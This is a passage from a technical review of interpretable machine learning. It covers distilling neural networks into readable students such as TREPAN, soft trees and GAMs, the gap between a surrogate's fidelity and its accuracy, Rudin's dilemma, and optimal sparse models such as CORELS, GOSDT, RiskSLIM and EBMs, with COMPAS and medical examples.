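In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, had already presented TREPAN, which uses only the teacher's predicted class. Its advantage comes from extra data. An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of cases as the tree grows: after three levels of even splits, a dataset of 303 patients leaves about 38 at each node. TREPAN can make up more patients and ask the network to classify them. It works as follows:

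1. The network labels all the training cases, and these labels replace the true ones.
2. TREPAN picks the node to split next by the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network.
3. It generates artificial cases that satisfy every condition on the path to that node, until at least 1,000 real and artificial cases are available, and the network labels the new ones.
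4. It searches for the split that best separates the network's classes. A split can be an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. It stops splitting a node once nearly all cases there get the same class from the network, and stops altogether at 15 internal nodes.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with trees that two standard algorithms, C4.5 and ID2-of-3, grew from the true labels. TREPAN's trees were more accurate on all four datasets, although the difference was not statistically significant on one. They were also smaller. For recognising protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 internal nodes and C4.5's had 155.

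TREPAN draws each feature's value independently, subject to the conditions on the path through the tree, so some of its artificial patients combine values that no real patient has. The tree may then use splits to describe how the network classifies these unrealistic patients. C4.5, like CART, chooses its splits by rules of thumb, so even if TREPAN beats it, another method might learn an equally good tree directly from the labels.

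### The soft decision tree

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, designed a decision tree to learn from soft targets. Each internal node has a filter w, which is a list of weights with one for each pixel, and a constant b. The node sends an input x to the right with probability σ(x·w + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Because every step is smooth, gradient descent can adjust all the nodes together instead of choosing splits one at a time. A penalty discourages nodes from sending nearly all inputs down one side. The tree's prediction comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach.

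On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the teacher network classified 99.21% of test images correctly. A soft tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% when trained on the labels and 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the labels and the network's predictions. Distillation closed about half of the gap, but the tree still made four times as many errors as the network. On positions from the game Connect Four, distillation raised a tree's accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%.

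These trees are harder to read than ordinary decision trees because following one prediction requires examining eight filters, each with 784 weights. They therefore fail Lipton's test of simulatability. Some filters do make sense when displayed as pictures. For example, one node separates 3s from 8s by detecting ink in the two places where a 3 would have to close to become an 8.

### Distill-and-Compare: auditing a secret score

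Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, used distillation to audit risk-scoring models that outsiders cannot query but whose scores they can see. They trained two GAMs on the same people and features. The mimic model minimises the squared difference between its predictions and the black box's scores, and the outcome model predicts what happened to the people. Since a GAM is a sum of curves, an auditor can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's to see at which ages the score departs from the outcomes.

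They first checked the method on scores whose inputs were public. One score for stops by New York police gives 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 point each for two other circumstances. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. For a Chicago police score, the mimic model showed effects for the eight features that the department says it uses and none for eight that it says it does not use.

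On COMPAS, the two models agreed about the effect of prior offences, but at ages 18 and 19 the mimic model showed low risk where the outcome model showed the highest. The mimic model's typical error was about 2 points on a ten-point scale, and a random forest did no better. Tan and colleagues suspected that the data lacked something COMPAS uses. They reasoned that if a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic and outcome models should make their largest errors on the same people. The two models' errors were slightly but clearly correlated for COMPAS (between 0.10 and 0.13) and close to uncorrelated for the other three scores in the study. The differences between the curves are therefore only leads for further investigation. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the mimic model predicted arrests better than the outcome model, so their study does not show whether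 distillation improves accuracy.

### Do recent students beat models trained on labels?

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) reports the most direct recent test, in which logic networks were trained on 20 tabular datasets with and without a teacher network. Each logic network turns numeric inputs into yes-or-no conditions, combines these through two-input logic gates, and counts the gates that vote for each class. One such model labelled a patient as having hepatitis C by 8 votes to 7, and a reader can trace the votes back to thresholds on a few blood measurements.

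| Student and data | Teacher | Student trained on labels | Distilled student | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craven and Shavlik, heart disease (303 cases) | 84.5% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 73% |
| Same, voting records (435) | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 53% |
| Same, DNA promoters (468) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 52% |
| Same, protein-coding DNA (20,000) | 94.1% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 16% |
| Frosst and Hinton, MNIST | 99.2% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 49% |
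| Same, printed letters | 95.9% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 17% |
| Suh and Jha, mean of 20 datasets | 85.5% | 76.9% | 77.1% | 2% |

For Craven and Shavlik, the table uses the better of the two trees grown from labels. For Suh and Jha, it uses the version of their method that searches over all settings together, and the figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. That version beat ordinary training on ten datasets, tied on two and did worse on eight. Suh and Jha emphasise gains of up to 15 points, but they pick the best of four versions for each dataset by test accuracy, which favours lucky results. On the liver data, the best version gained 15.6 points, while the other three gained between 0.5 and 4.6.

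TREPAN closes less of the gap as the dataset grows, from 73% with 303 patients to 16% with 20,000 stretches of DNA. This is what one would expect if the network mainly makes up for scarce data, since its answers would add little when there are already plenty of labelled cases. Even the best result leaves about a quarter of the gap open, so distillation has not produced a readable model as accurate as the network.

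Distillation can still save time. On a large census dataset, training without a teacher took Suh and Jha 13 hours, most of it spent searching for good settings. With a teacher, they skipped the search and reached almost the same accuracy in three hours (82.60% against 82.64%).

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN, a large pretrained network for tables, to identify which features act together. It then trains a GAM with those interaction terms on the true labels rather than on the network's predictions. Across 79 small datasets, these GAMs ranked better on average than GAMs whose interactions came from the standard selection method. In a comparison of six models on regression datasets, the best GAM ranked ahead of XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of trees, but behind TabPFN.

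*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) selects rules from a tree ensemble. At every size tested, the resulting rule sets predicted better than both readable tree models built directly from the data and single trees trained to imitate the ensemble. This is partly because a rule set is more flexible than a compact tree of the same size.

In control problems, developers often have no labels to train a tree on, because the network learned by trial and error. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a tree with 100 leaves, distilled from such a network. The tree chooses the same switching action as the network in 78.3% of test situations, and its choice is among the network's top three in 99.9%. Its first split depends on which of two connection points a particular piece of equipment uses, which an engineer can understand at once.

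### High fidelity does not guarantee high accuracy

Developers often report a student's fidelity as if it were accuracy. Take again the teacher that is right on 85 of 100 cases in a two-class task, and the student that agrees with it on 90. On each of the 10 cases where they differ, exactly one of them is right. If the teacher is right on d of those 10, the student loses d correct answers and gains 10 − d, so it is right on

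85 − d + (10 − d) = 95 − 2d

cases. This gives the range stated earlier, from 75 when d is 10 to 95 when d is 0. If the student departs from the teacher at random, d averages 8.5 and the student is right on 78.

The same calculation can be done for TREPAN on the promoter data, where the network was right on 90.6% of cases, the tree was right on 87.6%, and the two agreed on 85.7%. Out of 100 cases, the tree must have been wrong on about nine that the network got right, and right on about six that the network got wrong. The network made only about nine mistakes in total, so someone who used the tree to find out why the network goes wrong would miss most of them.

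A surrogate can also have high fidelity to its network but predict less accurately than a model of the same type trained on the data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in those outputs (an R² of 0.92), but its R² on the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained on the costs. If the network had been right on average for every kind of customer, the two linear models would have been nearly the same, because random errors around the average cancel out in a least-squares fit. The surrogate had therefore probably copied systematic errors from the network. This is one small experiment, but it shows that a developer who wants an accurate linear model should also fit one to the data.

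### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin turns the gap between a copy and its original into an argument against explaining black boxes with surrogates at all. It runs in four steps:

1. If a readable surrogate matches the black box on every input, the black box is redundant, because people could use the surrogate instead.
2. If the surrogate does not match everywhere, it is wrong about the black box for some inputs.
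3. Users cannot tell which inputs those are.
4. They therefore cannot trust the explanation of any particular decision, and so cannot trust the black box on the strength of its explanations.

She also objects that a surrogate may use different features from the original, as ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS may have done with race. To see how this can happen, imagine a secret score that depends only on age and is 9 at age 20, 3 at age 40 and 3 at age 60, with equally many defendants of each age. The best straight line gives 8, 5 and 2, which is too low for the youngest and oldest and too high for those in the middle. If 60% of the 20-year-olds are Black but only 40% of the older defendants are, a linear model with both age and race fits better than one with age alone. It adds about 0.3 points for being Black, although the secret score ignores race.

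Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partially reconstructed COMPAS and found that it does not seem to be linear in age, contrary to its creator's statements. After they subtracted the estimated age curve, the remainder did not necessarily depend on race. Tan and colleagues' mimic model allows a curve for age, so it avoids ProPublica's mistake of assuming linearity, but it still shows an effect of race. This effect does not establish that COMPAS depends on race, since race may be a proxy for a feature missing from their data. Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions", because they describe trends in a black box's outputs but not how it computes them.

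### Can users tell where a surrogate is wrong?

Anyone who can run both the network and its surrogate can check whether the surrogate is wrong about a given case by comparing their outputs, so the claim that users cannot tell is the weakest step in the argument. If the network's output is to refuse parole and the surrogate tree's is to grant it, the board knows that the tree does not explain the refusal. Users are unable to make this comparison only when they cannot query the black box, as with COMPAS, or when they receive the tree without the network's outputs.

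Developers can also measure fidelity region by region. If the two models agree on all of 3,000 cases drawn at random from one age group, they very probably disagree on fewer than one in 1,000 cases in that group. Measured fidelity depends heavily on which cases are used. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity only relative to a stated distribution of inputs. In Eshbaugh's experiment on California house prices, a linear surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in middle-income areas but 0.29 in the poorest tenth.

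Some methods offer formal guarantees. In *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) search for surrogate trees that balance fidelity against size, then use a logic solver to check that no tree within a set margin improves one without worsening the other. They note that an earlier method gives a statistical guarantee of fidelity. With these methods, a developer can find out how faithful a surrogate is on average and whether a better one of similar size exists.

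None of this answers Rudin's point about features, because two models can agree on every tested case for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studied open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that matching predictions did not imply matching feature attributions. The board can test some of the tree's reasons on the network itself. For example, if the tree implies that one fewer prior offence would have secured parole, the board can change that entry and run the network again. But a board that checks each reason this way is relying on the network's answers and using the tree only to choose its queries.

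### Idealised models and perfect copies

Another reply is that physicists learn from models that ignore friction. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that surrogates can likewise give real understanding, provided that users know where the surrogates are inaccurate. It adds that an interpretable model is also a simplification, but of the world rather than of a black box.

That parallel doesn't address what a prisoner refused parole wants to know, which is why the board's model scored him as it did. An interpretable model may make wrong predictions, but its explanation of the score is exact, whereas a surrogate's is only approximate. The condition about known departures is also hard to meet. A physicist can use a theory of friction to predict where the simple model will fail, but a network's developer has no such theory and has to find the failures by testing.

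Defending surrogates as idealisations works better when scientists use them to look for ideas. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even then, a network that predicts a disease perfectly may rely on correlations that have nothing to do with how the disease works. A perfect description of that network can suggest a mechanism, but scientists need independent theory or experiments to confirm it.

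The most effective reply to Rudin's dilemma is that a perfect copy does make the black box redundant, and that this is the goal. Frosst and Hinton use the tree for predictions, and Suh and Jha discard the teacher after training. Once the network is retired, the student can be judged on accuracy alone, like any other interpretable model, whether or not it resembles the teacher. Rudin has little reason to object, since she accepts black boxes as tools for developing models, for example to find out what accuracy is achievable. Her dilemma applies when an institution keeps the network in use and offers the surrogate as an explanation of it.

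### When does a small readable copy exist?

Retiring the network without changing its decisions requires a readable copy that is close to perfect. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, asked when such a copy exists. They consider a two-class model c, for example a trained network, and decision trees that may use only questions from a fixed class of simple ones, such as "is age above 30?". A tree's error is the probability that it disagrees with c on an input drawn from some distribution. They proved that exactly one of three cases holds for any c and any sufficiently simple class of questions:

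- **Not approximable.** For some distribution of inputs, the error of every tree, however large, stays above some fixed level.
- **Approximable but not interpretable.** For every distribution and every error tolerance, some finite tree is good enough, but no formula based on the tolerance alone limits how deep the trees must be.
- **Uniformly interpretable.** A single number κ limits the depth for all distributions and all tolerances.

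Their example is a model that outputs "yes" inside a circle of radius 1 and "no" outside. A tree that splits only on the horizontal coordinate cannot reproduce this model, because it cannot separate a point inside the circle from a point outside that is directly above it. A tree that can split along any straight line can approximate the circle to any accuracy, but the number of lines it needs grows without limit as the data concentrate near the edge. If no data fall in a thin ring just outside the circle, a polygon that fits in the ring separates the two classes perfectly. For a ring of width 0.1, eight lines are enough, wherever else the data lie.

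Surprisingly, there is no case between the second and third, in which the trees a model needs would grow slowly as the tolerance shrinks. The proof uses a voting argument. Suppose trees of some depth d can always do slightly better than a coin flip, say 51% agreement with the model, whatever the distribution. The minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees, for any finite set of inputs, a mixture of such trees whose majority vote matches the model on every input. A fixed number r of trees drawn from the mixture is enough to keep the majority right. Attaching each tree to the leaves of the one before, and labelling the final leaves by majority vote, gives a single tree of depth at most r × d, whatever the tolerance. If no such d exists, Bressan and colleagues combine the difficult distributions into one for which no fixed limit on depth is enough.

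A tree of limited depth can still be hard to read, since κ may be in the hundreds and a test on a linear combination of forty features is difficult to understand. The theorem also leaves open how to find the tree. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm for this that uses the network's internal structure as well as its outputs. It runs faster than the fastest known methods for learning trees from data or queries.

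A developer also faces only one distribution of inputs and can accept some error, so a short tree may be good enough even when the theorem puts the network in the second case. Even when no small model can copy the network, a small model can still predict outcomes about as well. Copying the network's noise-free function means reproducing every detail of it, including details that make no measurable difference to predicting noisy outcomes.

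## How are accurate interpretable models trained from scratch?

A developer who only needs good predictions doesn't have to copy every detail of a network, and can search directly among models that people can read. For tabular data, these are usually decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems that add up a few whole-number points, or GAMs. The search is harder when the model has to be simple as well as accurate. Newer training methods differ from older ones mainly in how thoroughly they search.

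### Paying for each leaf

The sum that CORELS minimises also works for decision trees if the penalty counts leaves, the end points at which a tree makes its predictions:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

| Tree | Leaves | Training error | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 30% | 0.35 | 0.305 |
| Large | 20 | 28% | 0.48 | 0.300 |

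At λ = 0.01, the large tree's 15 extra leaves add 0.15 to its total, while its lower error subtracts only 0.02, so the small tree has the lower total. At λ = 0.001, the extra leaves add only 0.015, so the large tree's total is slightly lower. The totals are equal at λ = 0.02/15, or about 0.0013.

Rudin and colleagues suggest choosing λ either by testing several values on held-out cases or by asking users how much accuracy they would give up for a shorter tree. Developers can also impose strict requirements. In a falling rule list, for example, the estimated risk must drop from each rule to the next, so a doctor can identify the most urgent patients with the first few questions. Such a requirement makes the best permissible model harder to find, even though fewer models are permitted.

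### Why greedy methods miss the best tree

CART builds a decision tree from the top down, choosing at each node the split that helps most at that moment. It prunes branches afterwards but never replaces a bad early split.

Suppose a machine has two switches, each on half the time, and fails whenever exactly one of them is on. A warning light shows the machine's true state 60% of the time and is wrong the rest of the time, at random. Knowing the position of one switch leaves the chance of failure at 50%, so CART splits on the light first. In both branches, knowing one switch still doesn't help predict failure, so CART's two-level tree stays at 60% accuracy. A tree of the same depth that splits on one switch and then the other is always right.

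Rudin and colleagues compare two decision-tree algorithms on Monk 2, a standard artificial test problem. CART's tree had 16 leaves and classified 75.7% of training cases and 69.4% of test cases correctly. GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees), which optimises the whole tree, needed only 9 leaves and reached 81.1% and 73.2%. Monk 2 is unusually hard for a greedy method such as CART because the answer depends on how many of six conditions hold.

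Greedy search also makes failures hard to diagnose. If a CART tree predicts badly, the developer cannot tell whether CART missed a better tree of the same size or none exists. Rudin warns that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy.

### How CORELS and GOSDT certify an optimum

Checking every possible model is out of the question. With 122 candidate conditions, there are about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, explain how CORELS discards most of these lists unseen, using a technique called branch and bound:

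1. It takes an unfinished list, which has some opening rules but no default prediction for the remaining cases.
2. It finds the share of all training cases that those rules misclassify, and adds λ for each rule. Further rules cannot undo these mistakes or remove the penalty, so the total is a lower bound on the score of every list that begins this way.
3. If the lower bound is no better than the score of the best complete list so far, it discards the unfinished list and all its continuations.
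4. Otherwise, it adds a default prediction, scores the completed list, and puts every one-rule extension in a queue.
5. It stops when the queue is empty. By then it has either scored or ruled out every list, which proves that the best one it found is optimal.

Suppose λ is 0.01, the best list so far scores 0.36, and two opening rules already misclassify 35% of the cases. The lower bound for any list that starts with them is 0.37, so CORELS drops those lists. With 122 conditions, this eliminates 120 lists of three rules, 14,280 lists of four, and all longer lists that start with the same two rules.

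Several other bounds shrink the search. At λ = 0.01, a rule that applies to fewer than 1% of cases cannot belong to an optimal list, because deleting it would reduce the penalty for length by more than it could increase the error rate. An optimal list also cannot have more than 50 rules, since a list with no rules is wrong in at most half of the cases. If two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, they cover the same cases, so CORELS keeps only the better one. Without this last bound, Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of a reasonable size. CORELS also counts unavoidable mistakes. If seven of ten prisoners with identical records are arrested again, every list misclassifies at least three of them.

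On the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried, CORELS generally found the best list in seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. The proof shows that no other list built from the conditions the developers supplied has a lower total of training error plus penalty. It does not guarantee accuracy on new cases or show that the developers grouped ages or prior offences in the best way.

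*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) introduced GOSDT, which applies the same idea to trees. After a split, the best subtree on one side does not depend on the other side, so GOSDT can solve the two subproblems separately. It also stores each solution for reuse. For example, splitting on age and then sex produces the same group of men under 21 as splitting on sex and then age, so GOSDT has to find the best subtree for that group only once. If the user stops it early, it reports an optimality gap, which is an upper bound on how much better the best tree could be. The paper describes the method as most effective with a small or medium number of features.

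### The three-rule list and COMPAS

The three-rule list in the parole example, which uses only age, sex and prior offences, came from CORELS. Angelino and colleagues compared such lists with COMPAS scores for 6,907 people. They divided the records into ten parts and tested CORELS on each part after training it on the other nine. They counted a medium or high COMPAS score, 5 or more out of 10, as a prediction of arrest. On average, CORELS lists were right in 66.5% of test cases and COMPAS in 66.0%. Both figures varied by almost two percentage points from one part to the next, so the difference is too small to show that either is more accurate.

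Neither model predicts well, since 46% of these people were charged with a new crime and predicting "no arrest" for everyone would be right about 54% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours CORELS, which was trained on Broward County records, while COMPAS was not fitted to that county. But none of eight other algorithms, including random forests, did better than CORELS by a statistically significant margin. The limit on accuracy therefore seems to come from the data, and the many extra inputs to COMPAS had no visible benefit.

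The simple lists also help clarify the dispute about race. Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use race, but none of its optimal lists included it. Yet CORELS and COMPAS both wrongly predicted arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The lists suggest a reason, because they depend almost entirely on age and prior offences, and the Black defendants in these data were younger and had longer records, averaging 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Readers can still disagree about whether such a list is fair, but they can see the rules it uses.

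Small changes to the data can change a certified optimum. With slightly different age groups, the ten training runs produced two main lists. For a 23-year-old with two prior offences, the list from seven runs predicts no arrest, and the list from the other three predicts arrest. A prisoner of that age could reasonably ask why the board uses one list and not the other.

### Scoring systems and RiskSLIM

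Doctors and courts have long used scoring systems, which are linear models with small whole-number weights. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens for sleep apnoea and recommends a test if the total is above 1:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 |
| Female | −6 |

A 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 25 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and goes for a test. Without high blood pressure she would score −2. She can work this out in her head, which would be harder with weights such as 41.1 and −61.8.

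Developers often get such points by fitting a regression and rounding its weights, which can make the model much less accurate. Rudin and colleagues give the example of weights like 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25, which round to 5, 6 and then zeros. Twenty features with a weight of 0.25 each can together add 5 points, almost as much as the first feature, but rounding removes them all.

The New York police score that Tan and colleagues reconstructed was built in a similar way. Its designers started with a regression on 7,705 variables, reduced it to 98, then kept the three with the largest weights and rounded those weights. Angelino and colleagues found that, on the same records of people frisked or searched for weapons, every CORELS list would have recovered at least 40% of the weapons from well under 25% of the stops. The police score could not match this at any threshold. At 1 point it required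 more than 30% of the stops, and at higher thresholds it recovered less than 25% of the weapons.

RiskSLIM, an algorithm by Berk Ustun and Rudin, searches for the whole numbers directly. It chooses weights bⱼ from −10, −9, …, 10 to minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + λ × number of nonzero weights

Here sᵢ = Σ bⱼxᵢⱼ is person i's score, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The first term is the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A score of 2 means a predicted probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13 if the event happens but 2.13 if it does not. With ten features there are 21¹⁰ possible sets of weights, or about 17 trillion.

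Standard software for whole-number problems can minimise linear functions but not curved ones such as the logistic loss. RiskSLIM therefore approximates the loss with a few cutting planes. The loss is bowl-shaped, so a plane that touches it at one point never rises above it elsewhere. RiskSLIM finds the best whole-number weights for the approximation, then adds a plane that touches the true loss at those weights. As it repeats this, the approximation gets closer to the true loss. The approximation's minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. Once the true loss of some set of weights equals that bound, those weights are proven optimal and RiskSLIM can stop. Hospitals use a RiskSLIM model called 2HELPS2B to guide treatment decisions in intensive care.

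Rudin and colleagues reported in 2021 that such methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of variables within an hour. FasterRisk, which Jiachang Liu and colleagues published in 2022, is faster but doesn't prove that its models are optimal. It first looks for sparse models with decimal weights, keeping several promising candidates at each step, and then multiplies the weights by various factors before rounding them to whole numbers. For example, multiplying a weight of 0.25 by 4 gives 1, whereas rounding it directly would give 0. FasterRisk usually takes minutes and returns a collection of nearly equally good scoring systems.

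### GAMs and the Explainable Boosting Machine

A scoring system gives the same number of points to everyone over 60. A GAM can instead give each age its own contribution:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each f is a curve for one feature, and β₀ is a constant. For yes-or-no outcomes, g converts a probability into log-odds, so the sum can take any value. Statisticians traditionally fitted the curves by backfitting, which adjusts one curve at a time to fit whatever the others leave unexplained.

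The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves from many small trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first implementation. It works as follows:

1. All curves start flat.
2. The program fits a small tree to the model's current errors, using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve.
3. It does the same for the second feature, and so on through all of them, then returns to the first. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds with a fraction, or learning rate, of 0.01.
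4. It repeats the training on different samples of the data and averages the curves.
5. It adds up all the trees for each feature to make a single lookup table.

The thousands of trees therefore end up as one curve per feature. The program makes a prediction by looking up one number for each feature and adding them, which takes very little time.

Because the learning rate is low, the order of the features barely matters. Suppose a dataset contains the same column twice, and the two copies together should contribute 1. At a learning rate of 1, the first copy contributes all of it. At 0.01, the first copy initially contributes 0.01 and the second contributes 1% of the remaining 0.99. Their contributions then grow in turn until they reach 0.5025 and 0.4975.

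A plain GAM fails on the machine with two switches because each switch's curve would be flat. EBMs can automatically find useful pairs of features and add a term f(xᵢ, xⱼ) for each, which a reader can view as a heat map. A pairwise term for the two switches solves the problem, but if a pattern depends on three or more features at once, a tree may express it better.

### When is a GAM still readable?

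An EBM's curves show exactly how it computes a prediction, so its users don't need SHAP to divide the prediction among features. But an exact account can still be hard to understand. A GAM with forty curves falls short of Lipton's simulatability, even though a computer can list the few curves that contributed most to one person's score.

Correlated features cause a subtler problem by splitting one effect across several curves. In the duplicated-column example, each curve shows only half of the effect, so someone who looks at one of them will think the feature matters half as much as it does. If the developer deletes one copy and retrains, the other's curve doubles in height, although the predictions stay the same. Real features are rarely exact copies, but blood pressure readings taken an hour apart come close.

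The pairwise terms that make an EBM more accurate also make it harder to read than a model with only one curve per feature. Forty features form 780 pairs. If the model includes ten pairs that involve age, a reader who wants to know the effect of age has to combine one curve with ten heat maps.

Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, object that even clear curves do not give the short rules that doctors and loan officers share, such as "risk rises above this value". For classification, their model allows each numeric feature at most one low and one high cut-off. On records of patients with a liver disease, the low cut-off for albumin (a blood protein) was 2.97, and 59.5% of patients at or below it had reached the most advanced stage, compared with 35% of all patients. The restriction reduces accuracy somewhat. On six classification datasets, FlagGAM's AUC was 0.003 to 0.017 lower than that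 of an EBM without pairwise terms.

However, a shorter model is not always easier to understand. Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people resist explanations that seem too simple for a complex matter. For loans, they propose feeding the results of several small models, such as one for length of credit and one for past defaults, into a larger model.

### What the search costs in computing time

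*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* measured training times for sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, with each job limited to one processor core and the final training to 300 seconds. GOSDT took about 100 times as long as an ordinary greedy tree. Its trees were much smaller but predicted slightly worse overall. So on typical data, optimal search mainly makes trees smaller, and the large gain in accuracy on Monk 2 is an exception.

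IGANN, a GAM that uses neural networks to form its curves, was the slowest method for classification, followed by GOSDT and then by EBMs and logistic regression. Running every method on one core made the comparison fair but disadvantaged IGANN, which would benefit from graphics processors, and EBMs, which can use many cores at once.

EBMs do not take long to train in absolute terms. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, trained one on census data in 240 seconds with default settings. With better settings, training took 26 seconds, excluding the time spent finding those settings, and the AUC was still 0.929.

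Optimal trees are slow to compute mainly when features are continuous. GOSDT needs yes-or-no features, so it turns a column with 1,000 distinct values into 999 questions about whether the value is above a given threshold. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) shortens the search by first training a black-box ensemble of trees, then using it to guess which thresholds and how large a tree to consider. In the paper's experiments on the COMPAS data and a credit dataset, GOSDT with guesses reached a given accuracy faster than a commercial program for optimal trees, with similar results on test data.

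Work in 2025 and 2026 has taken several approaches to the problem. In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) describe two methods from 2025. ConTree searches continuous features without first turning them into yes-or-no questions. SPLIT optimises only the upper part of the tree and fills in the rest greedily. This is a sensible compromise because a bad split near the top affects more cases.

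Tu and Fan speed up STreeD, a general program for finding optimal trees, by merging identical records into weighted ones, which doesn't change the best tree. With ten yes-or-no features and two classes, at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 different records can exist, so the records of 100,000 patients reduce to at most 2,048. Merging made STreeD up to 121 times faster on five datasets. STreeD must still search all combinations of splits, whose number grows steeply with the tree's depth.

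When there are too many features, a second version of their method works with a small set at a time and repeatedly replaces the features that the current best tree does not use. Each tree is optimal for its set, but the program may never try the best set. This version can return trees at depths where searches over all features run out of time or memory.

*Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) notes that interrupting this kind of exact search typically leaves an incomplete or lopsided tree, which may be worse than a greedy one. Developers who want a certificate of optimality therefore still do best with shallow trees and a moderate number of features.

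### What it costs in expert labour

Someone also has to decide what "readable" means for a given task, repair the data, as in Rudin's New York grid project, construct meaningful features and check the result. Rudin concedes that training a black box is much easier when data are clean and complete, and that many organisations have no analysts who can build interpretable models. She argues that for high-stakes decisions the extra work still costs less than a flawed model.

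Rudin and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary physician who wants to predict seizures from about 70 variables. She fits a sparse regression and rounds the weights, but the resulting model uses a single feature and is inaccurate. She then learns from a program for scoring systems that a more accurate ensemble exists and that some scoring systems match it. She rejects those that ignore age or raise too many false alarms, adds requirements to rule out such models, and runs the search again. After adjusting a few points by hand, she tests the model on new patients. Rudin and colleagues would like all the steps before that test to take a few hours, which is impossible if every new requirement adds another hour of computing.

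## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up on tabular data?

How much accuracy a developer gives up depends on which black box the interpretable model replaces. On a large public leaderboard, an EBM predicts about as well as a random forest or an untuned XGBoost, and slightly worse than carefully tuned boosted trees. Since 2025, large networks pretrained on tables have outperformed all of these by a wide margin. The best-known evidence that interpretable models give up almost no accuracy is older than the strongest of those networks.

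### Evidence for little or no cost

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, together with Google and several universities, ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. FICO released data on about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit lines. Entrants were supposed to build a black box that predicted who would fall seriously behind on payments within two years, and then explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University decided a black box was unnecessary and submitted an interpretable model, as Rudin and Joanna Radin recount in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). The model sorts the 23 features into groups, computes a small additive risk score for each group, and combines those scores into one. The team reported that it was as accurate as neural networks on the same data, and FICO gave the team a special award.

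This is good evidence about one lending problem, but the data suited simple models. One of the 23 features summarises other risk scores, so part of the modelling was done before the contest began.

Rudin's project on New York City's electrical grid started with much rougher data, including free-text repair tickets and cable records dating back to the 1890s. The most accurate models were sparse ones that used features the team had constructed during the project. Because the models were readable, the team could find errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy. A black box trained on the corrected data would presumably have improved too, so the project is stronger evidence for using interpretable models during development than for using them to make the final predictions.

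In a broader test, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, tuning all of them in 68,500 training runs. Their paper, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, concludes that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls this strong evidence but notes that the study covers few interpretable models other than GAMs. The conclusion means only that black boxes are not the only accurate models, so they may still be slightly more accurate on average.

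### A gap of 0.017 in AUC

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured such a gap while studying something else. They wanted to grade explanation methods by testing whether an explanation contains enough information to rebuild the model's predictions. For SHAP, the procedure is:

1. Train a black box and compute SHAP values for a sample of the training cases.
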